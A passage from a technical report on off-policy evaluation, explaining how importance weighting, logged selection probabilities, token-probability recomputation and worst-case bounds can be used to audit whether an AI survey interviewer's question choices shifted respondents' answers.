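| Plain | 40% | 3.6 | 45.0% |
| Self-normalised | 40% | 2.8 | 40.9% |
| Best baseline | 40% | 2.8 | 40.2% |
| Self-normalised, capped at 3 | 37.5% | 2.5 | 38.4% |
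| Doubly robust, perfect model | 40% | 2.8 | 40.0% |

Even a perfect response model hardly reduces the standard error below that of the simpler corrections, because it can predict that half of the people who said yes will support the proposal in wording G, but not which half. Agarwal and Kakade separate out the variance that comes from the unpredictability of individual answers, which the squared weights multiply. It accounts for about 99% of the doubly robust variance here. Models help more when the history largely determines the answers. A poor model reduces precision but does not introduce bias. For example, one that predicted 90% support from everybody would raise the standard error to 3.4 points.

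### Long interviews

The weight is a product, so small differences between two policies compound over an interview. Suppose the logging policy picks between two options with equal probability at each of ten points, and the target policy always follows one fixed route. A logged interview matches that route with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A matching interview gets a weight of 1,024, and every other interview gets zero.

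A log of 1,000 such interviews has a 38% chance of containing no match, in which case the plain estimate would be 0% and the self-normalised estimate would be undefined. If the log contained one match and that person supported the proposal, the plain estimate would be 102.4%. Even a log as large as Anthropic's, with 80,508 interviews, would contain only about 79 matches.

A target policy that also chooses at random loses less. If the choices are independent, the average squared weight for the interview is the product of the averages for each choice, which gives these approximate results for 1,000 interviews with ten choices:

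| Target policy's probability for its preferred option | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 50% (same as the log) | 1,000 |
| 60% | 676 |
| 70% | 227 |
| 80% | 46 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 100% | 1 |

With 50 choices instead of ten, the 60% policy's figure would drop from 676 to about 141. Namkoong and colleagues ran into this limit in simulations of medical treatment, where estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

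Liu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the variance of whole-sequence weighting grows exponentially with the number of steps. Almost every sequence ends up with a weight near zero, and the correct average depends on rare sequences with huge weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, even with self-normalised weights, it can take on the order of 2ᴴ sequences of *H* steps to reduce the mean squared error by a constant.

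A better estimator could still help in some problems, but Jiang and Li prove that when results may depend on the entire history, as they may in an interview, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below a certain sum. Each term in the sum multiplies the squared weight so far by the uncertainty that the next answer adds about the final result. Long interviews are therefore less of a problem if the later answers hardly affect the result, but if they do affect it, even a perfect response model does not remove this variance.

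Some methods avoid the exponential growth in variance by merging histories. A robot that reaches the same position by two routes is in the same state, so an analyst can weight states instead of routes. Liu and colleagues show that the variance may then grow only with the square of the number of steps. Applying this to an interview requires assuming that two people with the same summary, such as "has mentioned rent, is undecided", respond alike regardless of route. This assumption is risky because the route can affect later answers, unless the summary includes whatever causes that effect.

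Recent work on language models tries to avoid importance weights. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method for evaluating language models without the probabilities of their responses. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logging policy as unknown, trains a model of the agent's environment, and simulates the target agent in it. In an interview, the environment is a person, so the estimate would be only as good as the simulation of that person.

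### Single judgements and sequences

Importance weighting is easier to use on separate human judgements than on interviews. Bhargava and colleagues study logs in which a language model gives a ranked list of responses to each prompt and a person reorders the list by preference. They want to estimate how often another model's first response would be the person's favourite. The basic weight is the probability that the other model would produce the same ranked list, divided by the probability that the logging model would.

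Even one list can produce extreme weights, because seven possible responses can be ordered in 5,040 ways and most of those orderings are very unlikely under any particular model. Bhargava and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming that people's preferences depend on which responses are in the list but not on their order. This lets them compare the probabilities of sets of responses rather than orderings. If the list contains all seven responses, only one set is possible and every weight is 1.

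The experiment tested the estimators on 500 prompts, each with seven responses from popular language models. The logging policy used probabilities from a small model, Phi-3, and the target policies mixed these with probabilities from another small model, Llama 3. Plain weighting was the least accurate method at every list length, and weighting by sets was the most accurate for lists of more than two. For pairs, a model of people's preferences did well. The two best responses were usually about equally popular, so a constant guess of one half was nearly right.

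A person's ranking for one prompt has no effect on the next prompt, so each judgement has its own weight, and errors tend to average out over the 500 prompts. Ten separate choices between two equally likely options would give ten weights of at most 2, while the same choices within one interview can give a single weight of 1,024.

A ranking also contains more information than an answer, because it shows how the person would have judged each response if the model had put it first. An answer to wording F doesn't show what the person would have said to wording G. The assumption that order doesn't matter also isn't safe for interview questions, as the 1950 poll about American and Communist reporters showed.

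## What must be recorded about each question, and can it be reconstructed later?

Every importance weight is calculated by dividing by a selection probability, so an error in that probability causes an error in the estimate. It is safest for the questioner to save the probability when it chooses the question. Many logs contain only questions and answers, so the auditor has to work out the probabilities from source code, from the language model that wrote the questions, or from patterns in the log.

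### What each log entry needs

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full history as the questioner saw it, including its instructions | The auditor can't work out what the target policy would have asked, and hidden inputs can pass for effects of the questions |
| Every eligible question, with its probability | A question that the system had ruled out looks the same as one that never came up by chance |
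| The exact question displayed, even if nobody answered it | Questions that make people leave disappear from the log |
| The probability of that question at that moment | The weight depends on a reconstruction |
| The version of the policy, including the model and its settings | The auditor applies one version's probabilities to another version's choices |
| Filters, rejected drafts and retries | The probability describes a draft instead of the question people got |

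A saved probability makes up for some other missing records, such as the audio in the earlier example of an interviewer who can hear enthusiasm. The auditor still needs the history to compute the numerator of the weight, which is the probability that the target policy would have asked the same question at that point. If the target policy also depends on audible enthusiasm, a transcript isn't enough to compute that probability.

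The version matters most when opinions change during the survey. Suppose the questioner uses wording G after a yes 20% of the time in the first half of a survey, and a new version uses it 80% of the time in the second half. Among people who say yes, support under wording G rises from 50% in the first half to 70% in the second, so the average for the whole period is 60%. An auditor who doesn't know about the new version would see wording G in half of these interviews and use a probability of 0.5 throughout. The auditor's estimate would be 66%, because most of the interviews with wording G come from the second half. Using each version's probability gives 60%.

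Filters and retries change the probability after the model has written a draft. In the running example, people who said yes got wording G 20% of the time. A system could arrive at this figure by drafting G a third of the time, rejecting half of the G drafts as too blunt, and redrafting until something passes. Of every six drafts, four are F, one is an accepted G and one is a rejected G, so G makes up one in five of the questions asked. In general, if *g*(*q*) is the probability of drafting a question and *a*(*q*) is the chance that the filter accepts it,

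π₀(*q* | *h*) = *g*(*q*) *a*(*q*) / Σ *g*(*q*′) *a*(*q*′)

where the sum covers every possible draft. If the log kept the draft probability of one-third, the weight after a yes would be 3 instead of 5, and the plain estimate for "always G" would be 30% instead of 40%.

Discarding whole records is worse, because deleting interviews that went badly would let the outcome affect which records remain, and weights based on question probabilities can't correct that. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) warn of the same effect when engineers drop a model's responses because of their scores or postpone the long ones.

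### Checking that the weights average 1

The weights provide a partial check on the probabilities. If the log has support for the target policy, the weights should average about 1, as the earlier proof shows when *Y* is set to 1 for every interview. If support fails, the expected average falls below 1, but wrong probabilities can also move it. In the filter example, the weights average 0.8, which is a clear warning because with 1,000 interviews, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.05. Splitting the log by the first answer shows that the problem is among people who said yes, whose weights average 0.6, compared with 1.0 for those who said no.

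For long interviews, it is better to run the check on each choice separately, because the log may lack the rare interviews with huge weights. The ratio for a single choice should also average 1 among all interviews that reach the same history, and this average is much more stable.

If a log lists the probability of every eligible question, an analyst can also check whether those probabilities are accurate. When the questioner gave a question a 20% chance, it should have asked that question about 20% of the time.

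The weights can pass the check and still be wrong. In the example of the new version, the pooled probability of 0.5 gives weights that average 1, yet the estimate is six points too high. The weights always average 1 when an auditor estimates the probabilities as simple shares. If 100 of the 500 people in a group got wording G, each of them gets a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 500 regardless of why those 100 got it. The check is therefore much more informative about saved probabilities than about ones estimated from the same log.

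### Questions written by a language model

A language model writes a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. The probability of the whole question is the product of these probabilities:

π₀(*q* | *h*) = p(*x*₁ | *h*) × p(*x*₂ | *h*, *x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₗ | *h*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₗ₋₁)

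Here *x*₁ to *x*ₗ are the tokens of the question, including the one that marks its end. A question of 20 tokens has a probability of about 12% if each token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.08% if each has a probability of 0.7. Software usually stores the natural logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats, so that it can add them instead of multiplying the probabilities. A difference of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a difference of 0.02 nats changes it by about 2%.

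Some models write private reasoning before the question. An auditor can treat the reasoning and the question as a single action if the log contains both and the target policy's probability covers both. The probability computed from the question's tokens alone is conditional on that particular reasoning, so it leaves out other reasoning that could have led the model to the same question.

The software may also sample tokens with different probabilities from the ones it reports. Many systems use truncated sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. One common form, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the total is set at 90%. The software keeps the first three, with new probabilities of about 53%, 32% and 16%, and the fourth can no longer occur.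 An auditor who used the original figures would understate the probability of each kept token by 5%. If this happened at all 20 tokens of a question, the question's weight would be 2.8 times its correct value. The auditor would also conclude that the log has support for questions containing the fourth token, which the system could never have asked.

Temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable, causes a similar problem. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. If the software reports 20% for the less likely option, the auditor will use a weight of 5 instead of the correct 17. Li and colleagues conclude that the sampler has to report the distribution it drew the token from.

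They also recommend passing on the tokens themselves, because splitting the finished text into tokens again can give a different sequence. An auditor whose log contains only the text of each question may therefore multiply the wrong probabilities.

### Recomputing the probabilities later

If nobody saved the probabilities, an auditor might calculate them by running the same model on the same history. There is good evidence on how well this works, because companies that train language models by reinforcement learning often use one program, or engine, to write responses and another to recalculate their probabilities. Both engines should give the same probabilities when they use the same model weights (learned parameters). The 2026 measurements come from models solving mathematical problems, but the same numerical differences would occur with an interviewer running on the same kind of software.

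Li and colleagues found a gap of about 0.02 nats per token when the writing engine stored numbers in a compact eight-bit format, and less than 0.001 when it used a sixteen-bit format. These gaps are small for one token, but they can add up over an interview. The table shows the possible error if they all go in the same direction:

| Gap per token | One question of 20 tokens | Ten such questions |
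|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 2% | 22% |
| 0.02 nats | 49% | A factor of 55 |

In long responses, the eight-bit gaps did add up, to 8.9 nats, which is a factor of about 7,300.

Averages can hide much larger errors at individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap in each batch was small but the largest came close to 1 nat. In one example, the writing engine continued "The problem states" with "that", its most likely token. In the recalculating engine, the most likely token was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%. If an interviewer always took the most likely token, a recalculation like this would give a probability of zero to a question the interviewer had actually asked.

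The engines give different results because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many requests the computer is processing together, so even the original software can give a different result later. VeXact, an engine from the same study, fixes the order and uses the same calculations as the training software, and the results of the two then matched to the last bit. Exact recomputation is possible if the developer plans for it, but the software runs somewhat slower.

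Larger disagreements occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. Yu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a tiny numerical difference can change which components a model uses, which then affects the rest of the calculation. They measured the factor by which the two engines' odds for a token differed. In one trained model the factor averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens dominated.

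They also show why unlikely tokens suffer most. If *p* is the recalculated probability and *e*^ε is the factor between the two engines' odds, then

recalculated probability / original probability = 1 + (1 − *p*)(*e*^ε − 1)

With a factor of 2.7, a recalculated probability of 99% is only 2% too high, but one of 10% is about 2.5 times the original. This is a problem for an auditor because unlikely questions already get the largest weights. Yu and colleagues require the writing engine's probability to be the value recorded when it drew the token.

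The problem affects only the logging policy's probabilities. The target policy is hypothetical, so an auditor can define it as whatever a particular engine calculates.

### Exact wording or meaning?

When a language model writes the questions, the auditor has to decide which wordings count as the same question. If every wording is a separate question, almost any sentence has a tiny probability, and two interviewers may both ask about rent without ever using the same words. The log would then contain few or no interviews that match the target policy.

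The alternative is to pool wordings into categories, such as "asks about rent". The probability of a category *c* is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings:

π₀(*c* | *h*) = Σ π₀(*q* | *h*), over every wording *q* in *c*

The auditor could have the model write 1,000 drafts after the same history and count how many belong to the category. If 200 do, the estimated probability is 20%, give or take about 2.5 points. The drafts have to come from the original model and settings, and a category the model rarely uses may not appear at all.

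Pooling gives the right answer if every wording in the category has the same effect on the result, including any effect through later answers. It also works if the target policy uses the wordings within the category in the same proportions as the logging policy, because the average effect is then the same under both. If neither is true, pooling can hide the effect of wording, so an auditor who suspects loaded wording can't pool by topic. In the running example, wordings F and G both ask about the proposal. Pooling them gives every interview a weight of 1 and an estimate of 49.5% for "always G", when the true figure is 40%.

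*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* uses matching proportions. It treats the coach's choice of tool (web search, code, e-mail or none) and style (concise or detailed) as the action, and ignores the exact wording. One of its target policies always uses a tool, but picks the kind of tool in the proportions found in the log. The underlying language model also stays the same, so pooling the wordings is harmless if that model would word a reply the same way whichever policy picked the tool and style. Evaluating a new model with the same tools and styles would require a separate argument that pooling is harmless.

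### Polis: a rule read from source code

Polis is an open-source platform for public consultations, used by governments in several countries and by Anthropic. It shows participants one short statement at a time, and they can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements for others to vote on. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* describes the choice of the next statement as semi-random, based on a deterministic weight. This is promising for an auditor, because anyone who knows the weight also knows the selection probability.

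Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, worked out the weight from the source code and studied 119 Polis conversations with about 6.5 million votes. For a statement with *A* agreements, *P* passes and *S* votes in total, the calculation is

*a* = (*A* + 1) / (*S* + 2) and *p* = (*P* + 1) / (*S* + 2)

importance = (1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a*

priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

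*E* is the statement's distance from the centre of Polis's map of participants' opinions, so it is larger for statements that divide them. The last bracket raises the priority of new statements. If Polis samples statements in proportion to priority, a statement's selection probability is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant could see next.

The rule strongly favours agreement. Suppose two statements remain, each with ten votes and the same *E*. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, the first has 121 times the priority of the second, and the second has a 0.8% chance of coming next. Under a target policy that picks each with equal probability, a person who got the second statement would have a weight of about 61. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says that any approved statement might appear to any participant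 at any time, and the formula never gives a priority of zero. The log may therefore have support for a different order of statements but contain little information about it.

The formula also applies only to certain dates. Gelauff found that Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. An auditor who used the published formula for a conversation from early 2026 would give the second statement in the example a weight of 61 instead of the correct 1.

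Gelauff notes that the exports make it possible to estimate how closely actual exposure matched the intended probabilities, but gives no figure. One gap in the data is that the exports don't record when a moderator approved or rejected a statement, so the list of eligible statements is uncertain. Gelauff infers the time of approval from the first vote by someone other than the author, because Polis shows new statements quickly. That inference depends partly on the formula being tested, and it is weaker for the periods when new statements had no priority. Some of the resulting estimates are wrong, since in conversations where people tended to vote on everything available, 4% of participants cast more votes than the estimated number of statements they could have seen.

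Polis also updates its map of opinions repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result, but exports only the final state. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported opinion groups from the exports, so an auditor should expect *E* at an earlier moment to be approximate too. The exports give only the final settings, if any, and those for just nine of the 119 conversations include the setting that shows the organiser's own statements first. They also record votes but not which statements were shown, so a statement that made someone leave without voting on it would not appear in that person's record.

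When participants submit a statement, Polis records an agree vote for them without asking. The rows for these automatic votes should not get a weight, because no question produced them and so they have no selection probability.

How much this matters depends on the conversation. In 48 conversations, the typical participant voted on 93% of the available statements, so the routing rule mostly affected the order of statements. In another 64, the typical participant voted on 15%, and the rule had far more influence over which opinions the log contains. Gelauff recommends that platforms record what they show each participant and the routing probabilities at the time.

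### Tutoring systems: a rule fitted to the log

Auditors often have no source code. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, faced this problem with tutoring programs, which choose each exercise in the light of a student's earlier work. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Students | Exercises answered |
|---|---|---|
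| RoboMission (programming) | 20,556 | 258,670 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 4,066 | 97,571 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 14,567 | 473,582 |
| Pix (digital skills) | 100,000 | 2,978,909 |

They first fitted a Rasch model, which gives each student an ability *z* and each exercise a difficulty *d*, and predicts a correct answer with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *z*)). They then replaced each exercise with its difficulty, which pools all exercises of equal difficulty. For each position in the sequence of exercises, they fitted a bell curve to the difficulties that students of a given ability received. They used the height of the curve at the difficulty actually assigned as the selection probability.

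Girard and colleagues used these probabilities to find policies that set harder exercises which students could still solve. Their best policies improved this score by 24% on ASSISTments 2015 and 39% on Pix, according to the self-normalised estimate. These figures depend on the fitted curves, which Girard and colleagues say describe the overall pattern of assignments, not the programs' actual rules.

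The ability estimate is a particular concern because it uses a student's whole record, including the answer to the exercise under study and answers that came later. For the weights to be valid, the probability must depend only on what came before the choice. In an extreme example, a program flips a coin to give each of 1,000 students an easy or a hard exercise, and 80% solve the easy one but only 40% solve the hard one. If the analyst judges ability from that single answer, the "able" group contains 400 students who got the easy exercise and 200 who got the hard one. The fitted probability of a hard exercise in this group is one-third, so the 200 successes on hard exercises each get a weight of 3. The estimated success rate on hard exercises is then 60% instead of the correct 40%.

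The error would be much smaller in a record of 30 or 50 answers, where each answer has little effect, and the Rasch model also adjusts for the difficulty of each exercise. But an auditor of interviews should not treat a summary based on what people said at the end as something the questioner knew at the beginning.

Readers can also use the published results to check the weights. Dividing the plain estimate by the self-normalised one gives the average weight, which should be close to 1. On ASSISTments 2015, the average is 1.18 for the policy that Girard and colleagues trained to maximise the plain estimate, and 0.74 for the policy that would be best if the Rasch model were correct. An average above 1 suggests that the fitted probabilities are too low for the exercises the policy tends to choose, and training on the plain estimate favours policies that choose such exercises. An average below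 1 suggests that the policy chooses difficulties that the program rarely or never assigned. The weights also adjust for changes in which students remain at each position, so errors in that adjustment could contribute to either gap.

Some of the fits failed visibly. Pix gives every student the same first exercise, so Girard and colleagues dropped that position. They also dropped three positions in RoboMission, where many students got the easiest exercise and the rest were spread over harder ones, a pattern that a single bell curve can't match.

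### A health coach: probabilities for single turns

The health coaching study had much less data, with seven students and 280 rated replies. The log did not contain the coach's probabilities, so the researchers trained one classifier to predict its tool and another to predict its style. They multiplied the two predicted probabilities to estimate the probability of each reply's combination of tool and style, which assumes that the two choices are independent given the conversation state and the user's characteristics.

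The researchers reported that the predictions differed from actual frequencies by an average of 5 percentage points for style and about 16 for tools. With a 16-point error, a true probability of 20% could be estimated as 36%, which would make the weight 2.8 instead of 5. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and used a doubly robust estimator for the users' ratings, which gives some protection if the model of the ratings is good.

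Even apart from these errors, the results are imprecise. The policy of always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.30, but its 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.52.

Fitted probabilities are another reason to limit claims to single turns, as this study does. If each ratio were 10% too high, the product over 30 turns would be 17 times too large.

### When fitted probabilities help, and when they invent support

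Fitted probabilities can give a more precise estimate than saved ones if the model is right. In the uneven log from the previous section, 120 of the 500 people who said yes got wording G. The saved probability of 20% led to a plain estimate of 45%. The fitted probability is 120/500, or 24%, which gives a weight of 4.17 and an estimate of 40%. Using the fitted probability corrects for too many people getting G by chance, and reduces the standard error over many logs from 3.6 points to about 2.8.

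A wrong model removes this advantage and can do serious harm. The following table compares several ways of estimating the result of "always G", using the uneven log and a log from a deterministic policy that uses F after every yes and G after every no:

| Log and source of the probabilities | Probability of G after a yes | Probability of G after a no | Average weight | Plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
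| Uneven log, saved | 20% | 70% | 1.1 | 45% |
| Uneven log, fitted using the first answer | 24% | 70% | 1.0 | 40% |
| Uneven log, fitted without the first answer | 47% | 47% | 1.0 | 35% |
| Deterministic log, saved | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 15% |
| Deterministic log, fitted without the first answer | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 30% |

In the deterministic log, nobody who said yes got wording G. With saved probabilities, the weights average 0.5, which shows that half of the target policy's interviews are missing. Half of all people got G, so the model that leaves out the first answer gives everyone a 0.5 probability of getting it. Its weights average exactly 1, so the log appears to support the target policy, but the estimate of 30% comes entirely from people who said no.

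A bell curve can also show support where there is none in a way that is harder to notice. The curve is above zero everywhere, so it gives some probability to every difficulty, including ones that a tutoring program would never assign to a particular student. If the program follows a strict rule based on details that the model leaves out, the assignments may look like random variation around an average. The curve fit poorly in the positions that Girard and colleagues had to drop, but here it may fit well, and the auditor would have no warning.

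More data doesn't solve this problem, because a larger log from the same strict rule would produce the same curve with greater confidence. Evidence that the questioner chose at random has to come from its code, settings or saved probabilities. With that evidence, an auditor can first establish which questions were possible after each history, then fit probabilities over only those questions to correct for chance imbalances.

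## Why do these estimators fail when earlier answers fix the next question?

Many questioners never choose the next question at random. In 2006, the HRS asked Social Security recipients how likely Congress was to make the program less generous. It then asked about cuts to their own benefits only if their first answer was above zero. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, study this widespread practice, which shortens interviews by leaving out questions that seem not to apply. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, explain that large companies also often rank products or videos deterministically, because trying so many possible rankings at random would be inefficient and risky.

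When earlier answers fix the next question, everyone with the same history gets the same question, so the log has no answers from them to any other question at that point. Importance weighting therefore fails, even though every question asked is known to have had a selection probability of one.

### Two worlds that produce the same log

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proves that no method of analysis can solve this problem in general. The example in Theorem 1 has two possible actions and an input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logging policy takes the action that matches the input, and the target policy takes the other.

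In an interview, the input could be the answer to question 1 and the action could be the wording of the follow-up. The logging policy uses F after a yes and G after a no, and the target policy does the opposite. This table shows whether people support the proposal (1) or not (0) in two imaginary worlds:

| Answer to question 1 | Wording | World 1 | World 2 | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | F | 1 | 1 | Yes |
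| Yes | G | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | F | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | G | 0 | 0 | Yes |

In both worlds, half of the logged respondents answer yes, get wording F, and then express support. The other half answer no, get wording G, and then don't express support, so the questioner uses each wording half the time. But the target policy would use only G after yes and F after no, and neither combination appears in the log. It would record 0% support in World 1 and 100% in World 2.

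Any method that relies only on the log must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. A guess of 50% is wrong by 50 points in both. Any evidence that one world is more plausible than the other has to come from outside the log.

### The running example without random choices

The running example is less extreme, because half of the target policy's interviews are in the log. Suppose again that the questioner always uses F after a yes and G after a no, and that 1,000 interviews match the true percentages exactly:

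| Answer to question 1 | Wording | Interviews | Supporters | Weight if the target is "always G" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | F | 500 | 350 | 0 |
| Yes | G | 0 | None | Undefined |
| No | G | 500 | 150 | 1 |

The plain estimate is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. The self-normalised estimate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. The true value is 40%, and the average weight is 0.5.

The plain estimate is 25 points too low because it leaves out the people who would say yes and then get wording G. They are half of all respondents, and half of them would support the proposal. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves in general that, for a single choice, the plain estimate misses exactly what the unsupported choices would have contributed.

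The wrong estimates also look precise. The plain estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 points in the earlier log with random choices, where the same estimator was right on average. The self-normalised estimate has a conventional 95% interval of about 26% to 34%, which excludes the true value.

### Which values fit the log?

Let *g* be the share of people in the yes group who would support the proposal in wording G. The value of the target policy is then

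*V*(π) = 15% + 0.5 × *g*

The log contains no evidence about *g*, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the value could be anything from 15% to 65%.

This range is too wide to settle an accusation of steering. Recorded support under the logging policy was 50%, so compared with "always G" the policy may have raised support by up to 35 points or lowered it by up to 15. The true effect is a rise of 10 points, but the auditor can't tell whether the policy raised or lowered support.

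The same reasoning gives a general rule. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a target policy into a part that the log identifies and a part that it doesn't. Let *A* be the identified part, which the plain estimator estimates, and let *s* be the supported share. If every answer is between a minimum ℓ and a maximum *u*, then

*A* + (1 − *s*)ℓ ≤ *V*(π) ≤ *A* + (1 − *s*)*u*

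The width of this range is (1 − *s*)(*u* − ℓ), which is the unsupported share times the range of possible answers. If answers run from 0 to 10 and the supported share is 80%, the width is 2 points. The ends of this range are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. They require limits on the possible answers, so a mean amount of savings has no upper bound unless the auditor sets a maximum.

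Manski and Molinari calculate worst-case bounds for the HRS question about people's own benefits. Of 10,748 recipients, 9,356 got this question. The average chance of a cut that people would give is between 34.4% and 43.6%. These bounds are 9.2 percentage points apart because 7.2% of people didn't answer the opening question, and so never got this one, and another 2.0% got it but didn't answer.

That calculation assumes that anyone who gave a zero chance of Congress making the program less generous would also have given a zero chance of a cut to their own benefits. The assumption is logical, but people's answers are not always consistent. Without it, another 5.7% of people have unknown answers, and the upper bound rises to 49.3%.

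Such assumptions matter more when most people are not asked the question. In a 1990 survey of older men, also discussed by Manski and Molinari, only 192 of 2,092 respondents said they needed help with personal care and were therefore asked about bathing. About 7.3% of the whole sample reported receiving help with bathing. If every man who wasn't asked would have said no, asking everyone would also have recorded 7.3%. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as 98%.

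### Why don't more interviews help?

A larger log reduces sampling error but adds no evidence about *g*. This table gives the range for the running example, extended at each end by the usual 95% margin for sampling error:

| Interviews | Range for "always G" |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.8% to 68.0% |
| 100,000 | 14.8% to 65.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 15.0% to 65.0% |

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) recommends reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately. An "outer" interval covers sampling error, and an "inner" interval covers uncertainty about choices that the logging policy made rarely or never. If the inner interval is wider, more interviews of the same kind will not narrow it much, and the questioner has to ask different questions.

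The work includes an experiment on the Bing search engine, in which researchers randomly varied a threshold that controls which ads get the most prominent positions. They logged 22 million pages of search results over five weeks. They used this log to predict the results of lowering the threshold by about 18%, and the prediction was accurate when checked against a separate live test. But the inner interval widened sharply for thresholds outside the range covered by the random variation, despite the size of the log.

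### Which policy has to choose at random?

The target policy can be deterministic. Its probabilities are in the numerator of the importance weight, so a zero only means that the target policy would not have produced that interview. But the logging policy's probabilities are in the denominator, and if one is zero, an interview the target policy might produce can never appear in the log.

*Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, states that the logging policy must therefore choose at random wherever it differs from the target policy. So a log from a completely deterministic policy has full support only for that policy.

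Support depends on what the questioner could have asked after each history, not just on how often each question was asked overall. In the running example, 500 people got wording G, but all of them had said no to question 1, so their interviews provide no evidence about how people who said yes would respond to G.

The estimate would be correct if the questioner had ignored the first answer and alternated, giving F to one person and G to the next. With 1,000 people, G would go to about 250 who said yes and 250 who said no. About 125 of those who said yes and 75 of those who said no would support the proposal, which is 200 out of 500, or the correct 40%. Alternating works without random numbers because the questioner sometimes asks F and sometimes G after the same history, and the order in which people arrive is unrelated to their answers.

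Langford and colleagues prove that this works in general if each person is drawn independently from the population and the choice doesn't depend on that person's input. With two wordings used equally often, their 95% bound on the error is over 40 points for 1,000 people and 1.7 points for a million. The bound is very cautious, but unlike the 50-point range in the deterministic example, it shrinks as the log grows. Changes in policy version can sometimes help for the same reason (see the next section).

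### Measuring the supported share in longer interviews

In a long interview, the target policy may be able to reach too many histories for an auditor to check each one. The average weight offers a shortcut, because its expected value is the supported share. To see why, take the expected weight over all the interviews that the logging policy could produce:

E₀[*w*] = Σ P₀ × (P / P₀) = Σ P

Both sums leave out interviews for which P₀ is zero. P and P₀ contain the same terms for people's background facts and answers, so if P₀ is zero and P is not, the logging policy had zero probability of asking at least one of the questions. The last sum, the supported share, is the probability that the target policy completes an interview without asking any such question.

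Sachdeva and colleagues prove this result for a single choice. In their simulations, the average weight plus the true unsupported share approached 1 as the log grew.

If the logging policy is deterministic, every denominator is 1, so an interview's weight is the probability that the target policy would have asked the same questions. If the target policy is also deterministic, the weight is 1 for interviews it would have conducted identically and 0 for the rest. For example, an auditor may want to know what a deterministic AI interviewer would have recorded without one disputed habit, which appears in 30% of the logged interviews. The supported share is then 70%, and the worst-case range for a yes-or-no item is 30 percentage points wide. Because no weight can exceed 1, the standard error of the average weight is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 interviews.

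Small departures from the log add up over an interview. This table shows the supported share if the target policy has the same chance of leaving the log at each question:

| Chance of leaving the log at each question | After 5 questions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

As with the weights, an estimate for a single item needs support only up to that item.

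The average weight is harder to interpret if the logging policy chooses at random. In the earlier example with ten choices and 1,000 interviews, the average weight has a 38% chance of being zero even with full support, so the auditor would still need to check the questioner's code or saved probabilities.

Full support can also be almost useless when interviews are long. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a case in which the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least one-sixth after every history. In an interview version, the effect of an early question would last until the interviewer changed the subject, and the target policy would never change it. Only logged interviews that also stayed on the subject would be informative. In Jajoo's model, such sequences make up 15% of the log when sequences have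 four steps, but only about 1 in 22,000 when they have 24. The best possible estimator needs 43 four-step sequences, or 143,982 24-step sequences, to have a 90% chance of distinguishing a true value of 25% from one of 75%.

### How an estimate can hide the gap

Each estimator gives a single number for "always G" because it fills in a value for *g*, the missing support among people who said yes:

| Estimator | Implied value of *g* | Estimate |
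|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 15% |
| Self-normalised | 30% | 30% |
| Doubly robust, model uses only the wording | 30% | 30% |
| Doubly robust, model uses only the first answer | 70% | 50% |
| Baseline of 1 | 100% | 65% |
| True value | 50% | 40% |

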